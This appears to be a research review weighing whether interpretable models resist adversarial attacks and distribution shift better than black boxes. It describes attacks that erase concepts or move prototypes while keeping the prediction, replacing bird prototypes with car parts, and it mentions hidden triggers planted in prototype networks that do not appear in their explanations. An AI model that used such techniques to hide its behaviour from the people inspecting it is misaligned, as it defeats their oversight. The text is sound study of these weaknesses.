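Using few features can make a model harder to fool. Suppose a linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker can change every input by at most ε. Then

largest change in score = ε × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

One linear model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and another has four weights of size 0.5. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, both models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.01 can move the first model's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.02.

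The advantage reverses if the attacker can change a single input by any amount, as when a loan applicant lies about income. Such a change can move the score by up to 0.5 in the small model and by at most 0.01 in the large one.

Concept bottleneck models and prototype networks can be fooled because they rely on an opaque encoder to detect meaningful features. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so that the encoder detects a red wing on a bird where people see none. Meaningful features might help if the encoder detected them reliably, since a wing can't become red without a visible change to the photograph.

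A readable structure can also help an attacker. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) point out that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour for a whole region of inputs. If a lender says it rejected an application because income was below $5,000, an attacker learns how the model treats everyone below that line and can try $5,001 next. They worry that competitors will copy the model. Copying a model is different from fooling it, but a good copy lets an attacker search for weaknesses in private. They propose giving narrower reasons that are still true, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because many attacks work by sending a model inputs and observing its answers.

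### Music that changes its mood

The clearest result in favour of an interpretable model comes from music. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested networks that rate film music for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. Their concept bottleneck model predicts seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance, then combines them in a linear layer to rate the emotions. One black box predicts the emotions directly. Another has the same narrow layer but was not trained to tie that layer to named properties, which tests whether the layer's shape alone makes a difference.

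Both black boxes also received adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. The table shows results before any attack, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Correlation with experts' ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Black box with an unnamed narrow layer | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
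| Black box with an unnamed narrow layer, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The researchers then attacked every model in the same way. The attack repeatedly adjusts the input in whichever direction increases the model's error, but never changes any value by more than 0.001. Error rose far more for the two ordinary black boxes than for the bottleneck model, which held up about as well as the adversarially trained black boxes. Some of the bottleneck model's predictions still fell far outside the range of the ratings.

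The bottleneck model started with a lower correlation than the ordinary black boxes, although their average errors were nearly equal. Adversarial training lowered the black boxes' correlation to about the same level. On this task, both ways of gaining robustness therefore reduced performance on ordinary inputs by about the same amount, but the bottleneck didn't need the extra computation of generating attacks during training.

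The bottleneck model also had more training data. It learned the musical properties from 5,000 annotated clips, while the black boxes learned only from the 360 clips in the film-music collection. Training on more music may make a network harder to fool, whether or not people can read its middle layer. Training a black box on the extra clips with some other task would help separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of readability.

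The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Hoedt and colleagues report very small p-values from tests with 359 degrees of freedom, which is consistent with counting each of the 36 test clips once for each of ten training runs. Repeated results on the same clips are not independent.

The attack may have been too crude to find the most damaging changes. Its step size was twice the maximum permitted change, so after the first step it could only switch values between their two extremes. Every model faced the same attack, but one with smaller steps might have narrowed the gap. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that one type of model and one task are not enough to support a general conclusion.

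### Does the advantage carry over to images?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that two earlier image studies that seemed to disagree can both be right because they measured different failures. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that concept bottleneck models classified more images correctly than standard networks under weak to moderate attacks. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that attackers could easily change the concepts the models predicted.

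To test this, the researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a post-hoc concept bottleneck built on the same backbone. Both classified pictures from an image generator. The researchers could alter these pictures by nudging the generator's internal code, which changes the whole picture gradually, or by flipping named concepts such as a bird's wing colour.

When an attack algorithm searched for the most damaging changes to bird pictures, the bottleneck model was more robust to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts. One would expect this if the concept layer filters out irrelevant variation but makes the label depend more heavily on the remaining concepts.

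Random changes, by contrast, altered the bottleneck model's prediction more often than the standard classifier's at every strength tested, although the difference was statistically clear only when five of the 15 concepts were flipped. On a simpler set of ten everyday classes, both models' predictions almost never changed.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, then no change smaller than

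R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. For changes to the generator's code, the standard classifier generally had larger guaranteed distances on birds, even though the bottleneck model had done better under attack.

So the better model depended on what changed, who chose the change and how the researchers measured the damage. This is one of the fairest comparisons available because the two models shared a backbone and faced the same attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a stress test rather than a head-to-head contest. They used only generated images on which both models initially agreed, and they warn that bottlenecks trained end to end may behave differently.

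### Prototypes for text

*Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models (BERT, BART's encoder and Electra) with and without a prototype layer. The layer classifies a text by its distance from learned points, and a reader can interpret each point by looking at the training texts nearest to it. Five standard attacks misspelled words or swapped them for similar ones until the prediction changed.

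The prototype version was harder to fool in all 45 combinations of language model, dataset and attack. On average, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against the plain models and 38% against the prototype models. The researchers attribute this to the prototypes acting as centres for each class, which makes a small change in wording less likely to move a text across a class boundary.

The comparison favours prototypes, though, because the researchers chose the settings that made the prototype models most robust. They varied the distance measure, the number of prototypes and the weights of three training terms, giving up to 270 combinations for each language model. They did no comparable search for the plain models. A developer who doesn't know the attack in advance can't choose settings this way.

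The choice of settings made a large difference in another test, which reused altered texts that had already fooled three other language models. Prototype models beat plain models in 93.7% of conditions with the best settings, but in only 31.2% when averaged over all settings. Attacks aimed directly at each model succeeded less often against prototype models, and this mostly held after averaging, so the advantage there doesn't come only from picking the best settings.

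The models' robustness was sensitive to some settings that also affect readability. Pulling training examples closer to the prototypes should make the prototypes easier to interpret, but pulling too hard made the models easier to fool. Models with only two prototypes, which would be the quickest to read, also did badly.

The prototypes can at least help a reader see how an attack worked, but only after the reader has noticed the error. One attack changed "Saint" to "St" and a later "saint" to "street". The model then classified a sixth-century saint as a place, and the closest prototypes changed from ones for people to ones for places.

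### Trees with a calculable worst case

Trees are readable and have no opaque encoder, but attackers can fool them too, because a small change to an input can move it across a sharp threshold and change the decision. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that single trees and XGBoost were vulnerable, much as neural networks are, and that training against attacks made both substantially more robust.

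A small tree does have one real advantage, which is that someone can calculate exactly how badly an attack could hurt it. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, let the user specify how far an attacker can raise or lower each feature. They then find every leaf that a case could reach within those limits, and count

errors under attack = number of cases with at least one reachable leaf that gives the wrong label

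Suppose a lender's decision tree approves anyone with an income of at least $30,000, and applicants can overstate their income by up to $2,000. If an applicant who will default earns $29,000, the case counts as an error because they can overstate their income enough to be approved. It wouldn't count if they earned $27,000, since they could claim at most $29,000.

Because the count is exact, a solver can search for the tree that minimises it. Vos and Verwer found provably optimal trees with two levels of questions for six datasets. Adversarial training of neural networks, by contrast, only approximates the worst case. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that researchers have also devised an optimal attack on tree ensembles, so exactness is not limited to readable models.

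Some of the accuracy lost under attack is unavoidable for any model. Suppose applicants can misstate their income by $2,000 in either direction. Two applicants are identical except that one earns $29,000 and will default, while the other earns $31,000 and will repay. Both can report $30,000, and then no model can classify both correctly. Vos and Verwer match as many such pairs as possible, using each case only once. If 1,000 cases contain 80 pairs, no model can be more than 92% accurate under that attack. Comparing a readable tree's accuracy with this limit can show whether the tree loses accuracy because it is simple or because the attack makes the classes indistinguishable.

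### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Sinha and colleagues attacked the list of concepts that a concept bottleneck model shows the reader. They altered images slightly so that a concept disappeared from the list while the predicted label stayed the same. The table shows how often this worked on bird images and knee X-rays. Hybrid training teaches the model the concepts first, then trains concept and label prediction together.

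| Training | Bird concepts erased | Knee concepts erased |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 59% | 54% |
| Joint | 66% | 62% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that ignored the concepts erased only 1% of them on birds, so standard robustness tests would have missed the problem. Other attacks added false concepts, or added some and removed others. In the jointly trained bird model, the attack that did both left an overlap of only 0.20 between the concept lists before and after (the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either). Two lists of 30 concepts that share ten have this overlap.

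The concepts can change this much without changing the label, even though the label depends on nothing else, because the label predictor uses the scores behind the list rather than the yes-or-no answers the reader sees. If a score falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer changes from "yes" to "no", but the predictor's input barely changes. The scores can also carry leaked information about the species, and this information can survive the attack.

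Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They started with photographs in which the network correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, then added noise too faint for people to see. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach.

An attack on 200 correctly classified photographs targeted each of the five best-matching prototypes and counted as a success if any of them moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. A separate attack on the predictions of the same two networks reduced their accuracy to zero, so the prototypes did not protect either the label or the explanation.

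Neither study attacked a black box for comparison. A fair comparison of explanations would attack a black box with a post-hoc explanation just as hard. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which invisible noise made post-hoc explanations misleading too. Their results therefore show that building an explanation into the model does not make it safe from manipulation, but not that concept lists are easier to manipulate than post-hoc explanations.

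An explanation can also fail without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on bird photographs after heavily compressing the images of half the species, which leaves marks that people barely notice. On test photographs compressed in the same way, the networks were 80% to 82% accurate. On the uncompressed originals, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%. The networks had learned to use the compression marks, but their explanations pointed to parts of birds. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, brought accuracy on the originals back to 76% to 78%.

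### A bird classifier with car parts

These failures happen because an encoder can give two image patches similar lists of numbers even if they don't look alike to a person. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this in *Birds look like cars* with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer. They replaced its bird prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars, then adjusted the trained network to work with the new prototypes. They did the same with photographs of bird species that were not in the dataset.

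| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The best model's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points when it classified birds by their resemblance to cars. In the two larger models, car parts worked about as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. The prototype pictures therefore matter much less to the prediction than a reader would assume.

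The changes were smaller than the pictures suggest, because the researchers chose car patches whose lists of numbers were close to those of the original prototypes, so the network could keep computing something similar. In one model, a prototype matched black bird wings to black car doors, and another matched a bird's eye to a headlight. The numbers may well represent a dark edge or a shiny circle, which a bird and a car can share. The original picture of a wing also didn't show which of its properties counted. People can miss this when the prototypes are birds, because they tend to see the resemblance they expect.

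Unlike in the other experiments, the attacker here changes the model rather than the input, which requires access that someone who only submits photographs doesn't have. The experiment tests whether the explanation means what it appears to mean. Because it includes no ordinary black box, it can't show whether prototype networks are easier to fool. Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who controls training can plant a hidden trigger that changes a prototype network's prediction without appearing in its explanation.

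### Images that should match nothing

A prototype network might at least recognise when it has no basis for a prediction. PIP-Net's developers intended it to abstain in such cases. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes how the network scores an image:

score for a class = sum over all prototypes of (weight × strongest match anywhere in the image)

No weight can be negative, so prototypes can only add evidence for a class. If an image resembles none of them, every class should score close to zero, and the network can abstain.

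Baniecki and Biecek tested this with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays. Given photographs of birds, the networks treated about 65% of them as the kind of image they were trained on, and never abstained. The researchers could not reproduce the much better results in the original PIP-Net paper, even with more favourable cut-offs.

The scoring method may explain this. At each place in the image, PIP-Net rescales the matches so that they add up to 1 across all the prototypes. The score therefore measures how well a prototype fits compared with the others. A patch of feathers that resembles no skin lesion can still get a high score if it is slightly closer to one prototype than to the rest.

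The test used medical networks and one set of unrelated images, so PIP-Net may abstain more reliably elsewhere. A standard classifier also gives an answer for any image unless someone adds a way to reject images, and the researchers did not report how one did on the same photographs. The failure removes a claimed advantage of PIP-Net but does not show that it does worse than a black box.

### Named concepts and adversarial training

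Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models where security matters, because named concepts are harder to swap than pictures. If a model is trained on images labeled for the concept "black wing", an attacker can't replace that concept with a car door unnoticed. A reader can also compare the concept's name with the photograph. But Baniecki and Biecek note that nobody had yet tested hidden triggers on these models.

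This defence is strongest when people have labelled the concepts in the same images that the model learns to classify. Concepts learned from another collection may not match their names, even before an attack. Naming the concepts also doesn't stop an attacker from altering the image, as the attacks that erased bird and knee concepts show. Almost anyone can check whether a wing is black, but a patient doesn't have the expertise to check an X-ray for a bone spur.

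Adversarial training helps against altered images. Under joint training, Sinha and colleagues could erase 66% of bird concepts without it and 32% with it. In ProtoPNet, it reduced the success rate of Hoffmann and colleagues' attack on explanations to 34% with ResNet-18 and 27% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Even with adversarial training, the two networks were right only 16% and 24% of the time, respectively, under an attack on their predictions.

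Black boxes can also be adversarially trained. When Sourati and colleagues did this to plain language models, those models beat the prototype models in 71.2% of conditions. The prototype models had their best settings but did not get the extra data used in adversarial training. In preliminary tests, Hoedt and colleagues found that adversarial training made their bottleneck model even more robust but reduced its ordinary performance further. None of these studies reports a full comparison of an interpretable model and a black box under the same attack after both have had adversarial training.

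## Does reading a model reveal how it will fail on unusual inputs?

A readable model that errs as often as a black box on unusual inputs might still be safer if people can anticipate its errors. Developers might find and fix a fault before anyone relies on the model, and users might notice a bad prediction in time to overrule it. The evidence that developers can find faults this way is much stronger than the evidence that users can notice bad predictions.

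### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data. The project's doctors explained that hospitals probably admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also sought help sooner, because they pay attention to their breathing. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used the pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed might send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

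The team chose logistic regression over the neural network. The regression model had learned the same pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a modern additive model. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, and had 46 features per patient. The additive model had an AUROC of 0.857 with ten pairwise terms and 0.854 without them. LogitBoost, a boosting method, scored 0.849, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02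 on these data, so the additive model roughly matched the network.

The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its 56 terms showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these results too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. Caruana believes the neural network had learned these patterns as well, but nobody knew to look for them in the 1990s because the rule-based method had not found them.

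Testing the models on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the asthma pattern would, if anything, have improved a model's score. The pattern becomes dangerous only when the model starts to change who gets treated, which is a distribution shift that the model causes. This is the best argument for reading a model, because two models can score equally well on every available test and both be unsafe.

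Reading the curves also showed where the model had no data. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, so the flat curve in that range is not reassuring. The hospitals had treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero. If a new hospital recorded the actual rate, a healthy value of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no training data.

### What the repair requires

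Because an additive model is a sum, an expert can change one term and leave the others alone. The pneumonia model turns its total into a risk with this formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, a risk of 10%, and the asthma term subtracts 0.4, which lowers the predicted risk to 6.9%. Deleting the term brings it back to 10%. An expert who believes asthma is dangerous can instead redraw the term so that it adds 0.4, which raises the risk to 14.2%. Caruana and colleagues centre every term on zero, so deleting one doesn't bias the model's predictions as a whole.

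The expert can't estimate from the data how much to add, because too few asthmatics in it went without prompt care. Deleting the term may not remove the whole effect either, since correlated terms such as chronic lung disease may carry part of it. For similar reasons, Caruana warns against dropping asthma from the data before training. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model would probably learn that asthma by itself raises risk. If the hospital has a record of earlier treatment, that might serve as the added feature.

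Caruana says that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, but explaining it took doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Whether to keep the rule depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should keep it, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. A reader who didn't know whether a feature should raise or lower predicted risk, or how the hospital would use the prediction, could read the faulty term without noticing the problem.

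Larger models are harder to check by reading. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, which tied with LogitBoost (both had an AUROC of 0.783). They showed the six most important terms for each of three patients and did not try to examine the full model. A term like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed in a model that large, particularly if it matters only for a rare group.

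In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an experienced researcher's impression, not a count. He also said that many end users never want to look at the model and just want something like a traffic light. If so, the safety benefit of a readable model depends almost entirely on whoever inspects it before release.

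### Finding the same faults from outside

Developers can look for such faults without reading the model. They could have compared the 1990s neural network's risk predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, then done the same for each of the other features. This method finds only the faults someone thinks to test for, but the tests take little effort, and a language model can now run them.

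Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained logistic regressions, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks on records from a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed these with eight clean models. In eight copies, the flaw reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much as had happened with asthma in the pneumonia data. The other 16 either predicted too low a risk for one group of patients or had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could get the model's predictions for made-up patients but could not inspect the model's internals.

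The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 36 runs on boosted trees and neural networks. All three misses were on one logistic regression, where the reversed effect was the smallest of the eight. The auditor couldn't look inside any of the models, even the readable ones, so the experiment can't show whether reading an EBM's curves would have worked better. It does show that this kind of fault can be found in a black box.

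The flaws were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds to look for. A short program written to find those three kinds caught all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15% described something they could not find in the model.

Unexpected patterns are also often noise. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 surprising relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. This matters for readable models too. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 reads the pneumonia model's curves one at a time and looks for surprises. A doctor who does the same will have to separate real dangers from chance patterns in the sample.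 Checking against later patients removes some of the chance patterns, but the asthma pattern would have passed that check for as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics first.

### When people see the model while using it

Unlike developers, users see one case at a time and have to decide whether to accept the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps users make this decision in four preregistered online experiments with 3,800 people.

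Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone who got this help saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, while for others the model was a black box. The model was equally simple in both cases, so any difference in behaviour came from what people could see.

The model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, and a sensible person should have lowered that estimate. The table shows how people responded when they could see the model's coefficients, with effect sizes calculated from the published test statistics.

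| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (by about 0.2 standard deviations) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections (about 0.3) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | No warning | Smaller corrections (about 0.4) |
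| 4 | (same 800) | Warning that the layout was unusual | No clear difference |

These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what advocates of readable models would hope for. A failure to understand the model can't explain them, because participants who saw a model with only two features were the best at guessing what it would predict. The researchers think the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, being able to guess the model's answer may also have drawn people's own estimates towards it.

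The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and among those with a model, people who saw the coefficients did worse than those who didn't.

The warning helped whether or not people could see the coefficients, and software that flags unusual inputs can also be added to a black box. In the user study in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw a score for how reliable a health prediction was, based on whether the input resembled the training data. They trusted low-scoring predictions less and were less willing to act on them. The study measured trust and willingness to act, so it doesn't show that people caught more errors.

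Reading the model showed the researchers how it would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that they designed the unusual test cases by looking at the model's coefficients, and that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficients did not help participants who were pricing apartments. The participants were members of the public using one linear model, and trained staff who work with a model every day might do better.

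Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, looked at shifted data more directly. Participants judged whether defendants would reoffend, or guessed people's professions from short biographies, with advice from an AI model. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others did not. For instance, a model trained on older defendants might advise on younger ones. On familiar cases, people with advice did worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases about reoffending, they occasionally did slightly better than the model, and they were less likely to accept its wrong predictions than on familiar cases.

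This supports the idea that people can add something when the data shift, but the explanations didn't account for the benefit. Participants who could change a case's details and watch the prediction change were more likely to call the assistance useful, but they were no more accurate. In the reoffending tasks, they were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they overruled the model.

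### Confidence in wrong predictions

Visual explanations might be easier for people to use than coefficients, since almost anyone can compare two pictures. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test whether explanations of image classifiers help people spot errors. They compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method that marks the image regions that mattered to an ordinary network, with three interpretable networks, including BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

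In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. They did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanation.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
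| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever method explained them. Explanations from BagNet and ProtoPNet helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones better than GradCAM's did, which is a point in favour of interpretable networks, but ProtoTree's explanations did no better than GradCAM's.

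The order changed in a second task, where participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would have scored 25%. When the network's prediction was right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, which is when people most needed help, they succeeded 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, not much better than guessing.

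Prototype networks are hard to interpret partly because they rate visual similarity differently from people, which is also why car parts could stand in for bird prototypes. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the network's was only 0.06. Participants had little trouble with the tree format itself, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

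The comparison between methods is loose. Kim and colleagues had to simplify the two prototype methods heavily, since a full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. The studies also had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether explanations made people more gullible or just failed to make them less so. The errors were on ordinary test photographs, so rare or shifted images could give different results.

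Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and at least 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Later work gives little reason to expect better results. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people answer questions using AI answers and post-hoc explanations. People who trusted the model and its explanations more tended to do worse, and the researchers warn that explanations people find helpful can do harm when they support a wrong answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that most studies of whether correct explanations matter to users have measured trust or joint accuracy rather than whether people understood the model. Explanations may therefore improve understanding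 in ways these tasks miss, although better understanding did not help in the apartment experiments.

### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

Familiar data may not be enough to determine what a part of a neural network does. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "man", and only sentences unlike those in the training data can show which. They argue that an interpretation deserves trust if it makes falsifiable predictions about new inputs.

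Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers trained to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The first rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers kept strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the first rule, for the test.

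All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they classified unfamiliar ones differently. Some counted brackets, some came close to the nesting rule, and many fell in between. Another 18 classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it gets many of them wrong. The researchers suspect it was left over from early in training. Someone who had worked out how these 18 models handled familiar strings might therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

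For the other models, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each position in the text. In some heads, attention on familiar strings separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest, which is the information required to apply the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

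Knowing how a model was trained was often more informative than knowing whether it had such a head. On held-out models, the presence of a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85, while the number of layers and other training settings reached 0.95. The heads were more useful for models trained with an unfamiliar combination of settings, where they reached 0.73 and the settings fell to 0.54, barely better than chance.

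The approach also worked, though less well, for 79 language models that turn English statements into questions by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The published rates imply that 45 of the 59 models with the relevant kind of head (76%) mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without it (40%).

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict by forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less often, which is consistent with those heads helping them follow it. Models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they signalled. In the question task, evening out the relevant heads' attention changed almost nothing.

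The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, but a forecast can use only what heads do on familiar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. About a quarter of the heads of the second type changed their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which may explain some of the difference. The question task is therefore clearer evidence that a sign can be useful without being a cause.

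Flattening attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it had large effects on unfamiliar strings. So removing part of a model and checking its accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor way to find out whether that part matters on unusual ones.

These were ordinary transformers. The researchers knew both candidate rules and had hundreds of models on which to check the sign, while a developer with a single large model has neither advantage. For brackets, it is also much quicker to give the model a few badly nested strings and see what it answers. Reading a model is most valuable when no such test is available. With the pneumonia patients, for example, finding out how asthmatics fare without hospital care would have meant sending them home.

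## Does transparency survive at the scale of language models?

Caruana and colleagues could look through all 56 terms of their pneumonia model, but nobody can do the same with the billions of weights in a language model. Researchers therefore try to make part of the model readable. Guide Labs adds a layer of named concepts near the end of an ordinary network, and researchers at OpenAI force nearly all the weights of small networks to zero. Since October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire have argued that ordinary networks are easier to read than most of the field believed. Most of the evidence comes from typical text, with much less on rare concepts and almost none on shifted or adversarial text.

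### A concept library written by language models

A concept layer needs training text with concept labels, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing library broad enough for a language model. They built one, called Atlas, almost entirely with language models. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, tagged 44 million short passages of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code. An algorithm grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name the others and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller network to assign these labels and ran it on 11 billion passages.

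The library reflects the text it came from. More than 3,700 concepts belong to areas of mathematics such as algebra and geometry, while about eight labels cover topics relevant to alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend). An auditor looking for a rare kind of harmful output in the model may find no matching concept.

People checked only samples. In one test, nine annotators saw the words that occur unusually often in passages with a given concept. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, in 27% they were unsure, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. In a second test, with 34 concepts, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted such words. The language model Mistral-Small named the words at least as well as people did, with its names averaging 3.98 and names written by other people averaging 3.50. Names taken from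 similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

It is less certain that the smaller network assigns the names to the right passages. A language model acting as judge gave the network's labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, and Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success. On other samples from the project, people gave slightly higher scores than the judge. Consistent mistakes matter more than random ones, as they do for image labels. If the network applies the label "Mediterranean cuisine" whenever a passage mentions olive oil, it will mislabel a passage about making soap from olive oil, and the language model will learn the mistake.

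### What the exact split guarantees

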